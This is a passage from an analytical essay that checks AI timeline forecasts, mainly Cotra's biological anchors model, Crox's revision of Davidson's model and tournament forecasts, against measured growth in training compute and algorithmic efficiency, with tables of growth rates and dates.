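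The forecasters expected effective compute, which includes better algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also measured 3.6-fold annual growth, but in training compute alone. Since the forecasters expected algorithms to improve 1.3-fold a year, their forecast for training compute must have been 3.6 ÷ 1.3, or about 2.8-fold a year.

Alexander describes the distance to transformative AI as twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the gap between the 10²³ FLOP used for GPT-3 and Cotra's median requirement of 10³⁵. At a steady yearly growth factor g, closing this gap takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ g years. The table applies this formula to the expected and measured rates, and to versions that correct only one input.

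| Case | Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Only training compute corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Only algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Measured | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Counting from 2020, the expected rate gives a date of 2042 and the measured rate gives 2032. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the difference between the two rates. Most of the rest probably comes from longer training runs. Astral Codex Ten says both forecasters ignored these but predicted spending and chip prices fairly accurately.

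The example also shows why a wrong growth rate can matter more than a wrong starting point. If Cotra's requirement were a thousand times too high, correcting it would shorten the wait by about five years at the expected growth rate and three at the measured one, whereas the error in the growth rate changes the wait by ten years. Similarly, Astral Codex Ten argues that the highest and lowest of the much-criticized anchors roughly cancel, and that keeping only a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast.

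However, the example simplifies Cotra's model. She expected spending and chip performance each to grow about 1.3-fold a year after 2025, so effective compute would grow only a little more than twofold a year. Her median was therefore around 2050 rather than the 2042 that steady growth would give. Astral Codex Ten argues that the correct figure for algorithms would by itself have brought her forecast very close to current ones. That is true of the steady-growth example, but she also capped the total gain from algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the medium-horizon anchor would reach that cap in a little over six years, and her 2040 budget would still be too small to cover the training it requires. A much earlier date would also have required a higher cap or faster growth in spending.

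Crox's own calculation is more complicated than the summary of it. He put the growth of effective compute at about 2.5-fold a year in Davidson's interactive model and about 12-fold a year in Epoch AI's data. Other accounts of Davidson's model put its early growth much higher. At 2.5-fold a year, effective compute would take 30 years to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, instead of 22.

When Crox put the newer growth rates into the model, the forecast date for full automation of the economy moved from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from a lower estimate of the compute required. Crox judged that AI systems from late 2024 could do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and Davidson had estimated that going from 1% to 100% of tasks would take about six orders of magnitude more effective compute. Working forward from those systems, Crox lowered the requirement for full automation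 from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP.

With both changes, the model gave a date in late 2028. Crox then allowed for slower growth in compute and other uncertainties, and his average across scenarios was 2030, with a range from 2026 to 2035. The correction to the trends accounts for only about half of the move from 2040. The other half depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to support with data. He considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible.

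Crox forecast that companies would train the leading models of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion to build. He has since agreed that this figure will probably be too low. He noted that a single training run might use only about 5% of a company's computing budget. If so, the total budget could far exceed what he expected even if the largest run does not.

### Explanations for the errors

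Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input, and her forecast for them was the furthest off. But more reading might not have helped much. Hernandez and Brown reported halving times of 16 months for image classifiers and 13 months for commercial software that solves mixed integer programs, a type of optimisation problem. Christiano thought Grace's older survey was consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even the fastest of these rates, about 1.9-fold a year, would have cut the wait in the example only from 22 years to 17, about half the reduction that the measured figures would give.

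Cotra could have used Hernandez and Brown's finding that efficiency in machine translation rose roughly fourfold a year. Translation is much closer to what GPT-3 does than labelling pictures is. One comparison over three years was a weak basis for a forecast to 2100, but it showed that the pace could differ widely between tasks.

This supports the explanation that ImageNet was a poor stand-in for general ability. Astral Codex Ten attributes the difference to difficulty. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task for which researchers had already found the best improvements, while there was still a lot to gain at the frontier. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Hernandez and Brown got almost the same rate for a more accurate classifier as for AlexNet, so the rate varied little with difficulty within image classification, though it varied a lot between kinds of task.

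The same problem affects the tournament's question about algorithms. The superforecasters' answer concerned only ImageNet, so it would be unfair to grade it against progress in language models. They probably underestimated the rate of progress even on ImageNet, since Erdil and Besiroglu found that the compute needed to reach a given performance in image classification halved every nine months.

Outdated prices explain some of the tournament's error on chips, and one team's warning about its own data is unusually direct evidence of this. Bad price data cannot explain the spending forecast, which affected the date more. A better explanation is that many forecasters multiplied current costs by a modest factor when costs were roughly tripling each year.

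In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as chip prices. The comment on her draft had made the same criticism. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed, though he had two more years of data than she did.

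The size of the resulting error supports him. Over ten years, the difference between 1.3-fold and threefold annual progress is 3.6 orders of magnitude. In Cotra's model, each order of magnitude adds roughly six to nine percentage points to the probability of transformative AI over the long run. Her model gave only an 8% chance by 2030, and the faster rate would add 20 to 30 points to a forecast ten years ahead if the limits on algorithmic gains did not apply.

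A distribution would have shown how much depended on the central estimate, though it would not have corrected a bad one. If Cotra had considered 1.3-fold, 1.7-fold and threefold progress, the waits in the steady-growth example would have been 22, 18 and 13 years. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a formal sensitivity analysis might then have identified algorithms as a critical input. Cotra had discussed which inputs mattered most and let readers change them, but they had to supply the alternative values themselves.

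The least flattering explanation is that social pressure determined the conclusion in advance. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that if Cotra had started with the right figure for algorithms, she would have adjusted other inputs until the date looked reasonable again. The commenter was suggesting ordinary motivated reasoning, not deliberate deception, and pointed out that Cotra's dates later moved in the same direction as opinion in her field. She also attributed the 2022 change largely to further thought and conversation rather than events in the world, which the commenter cited as further evidence.

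Alexander replied that he had become less suspicious after looking into it. Cotra had very little evidence on algorithms to choose from, and most of her other inputs had turned out well. Even if she had adjusted Hernandez and Brown's rate upwards instead of downwards, he thought, her date would still have been much too late. The commenter answered that none of the changes in her 2022 update was simply a faster rate for algorithms, yet together they moved her median ten years earlier. The commenter concluded that she could have reached a different date in 2020.

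Both have a point, but room for judgment only makes bias possible, and neither shows that pressure affected the result. The later change may also have an innocent explanation, since people who discuss the same question often change their minds together. Cotra made the change before ChatGPT shifted opinion more widely. The commenter acknowledged that the suspicion is hard to disprove. Another commenter had expected the opposite bias, with forecasters choosing early dates because they hoped to live to see AGI. Of all the explanations, this has the least direct evidence.

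### The disputed rate of algorithmic progress

Judging Cotra's largest error requires knowing how fast algorithms improve, which researchers still dispute. Astral Codex Ten compares her forecast with threefold algorithmic progress a year, but published estimates range from well below that to well above it. The next table keeps the measured growth of training compute at 3.6-fold and varies only the rate of algorithmic progress. The last column converts Grok 4's training compute into 2020 terms by adding five years of that progress.

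| Yearly algorithmic progress | Growth of effective compute | Years to cover 12 orders of magnitude | Grok 4's effective compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra and Davidson) | 4.7× | 18 | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| 2.1× (Gundlach and colleagues) | 7.6× | 14 | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| 3× (the usual figure) | 10.8× | 12 | 10²⁹ |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 36× | 8 | 5 × 10³¹ |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, Cotra's forecast was still too slow, but her error was smaller than the 2026 review suggests. If Ho is right, her error was much larger than the review suggests. The estimates cover different periods and kinds of progress, and none directly measures what Cotra was trying to predict, which is how much less compute a transformative model would need.

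The compute requirement can't be checked against an outcome either, since nobody has built a transformative model. Anyone who says her other inputs were right is assuming that 10³⁵ FLOP was about the correct figure and that transformative AI will arrive around 2030. Matching other forecasters' current dates is weaker evidence than matching an event, particularly when some of them use the same data from Epoch AI.

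The disputed rate also affects whether recent models count as a test of Cotra's lower anchors. Astral Codex Ten considers the anchor with a horizon of seconds ruled out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But Cotra's horizon measures how long a trainer must wait for useful feedback, whereas METR's measures the length of a task. Her short-horizon anchor also requires a model of roughly brain size and has a median of 10³¹ FLOP. At the threefold rate of progress, Grok 4 passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP but used only about a hundredth of the short-horizon median. At the tenfold rate, it passed both medians without being transformative, which would be evidence that the short-horizon estimate was too low.
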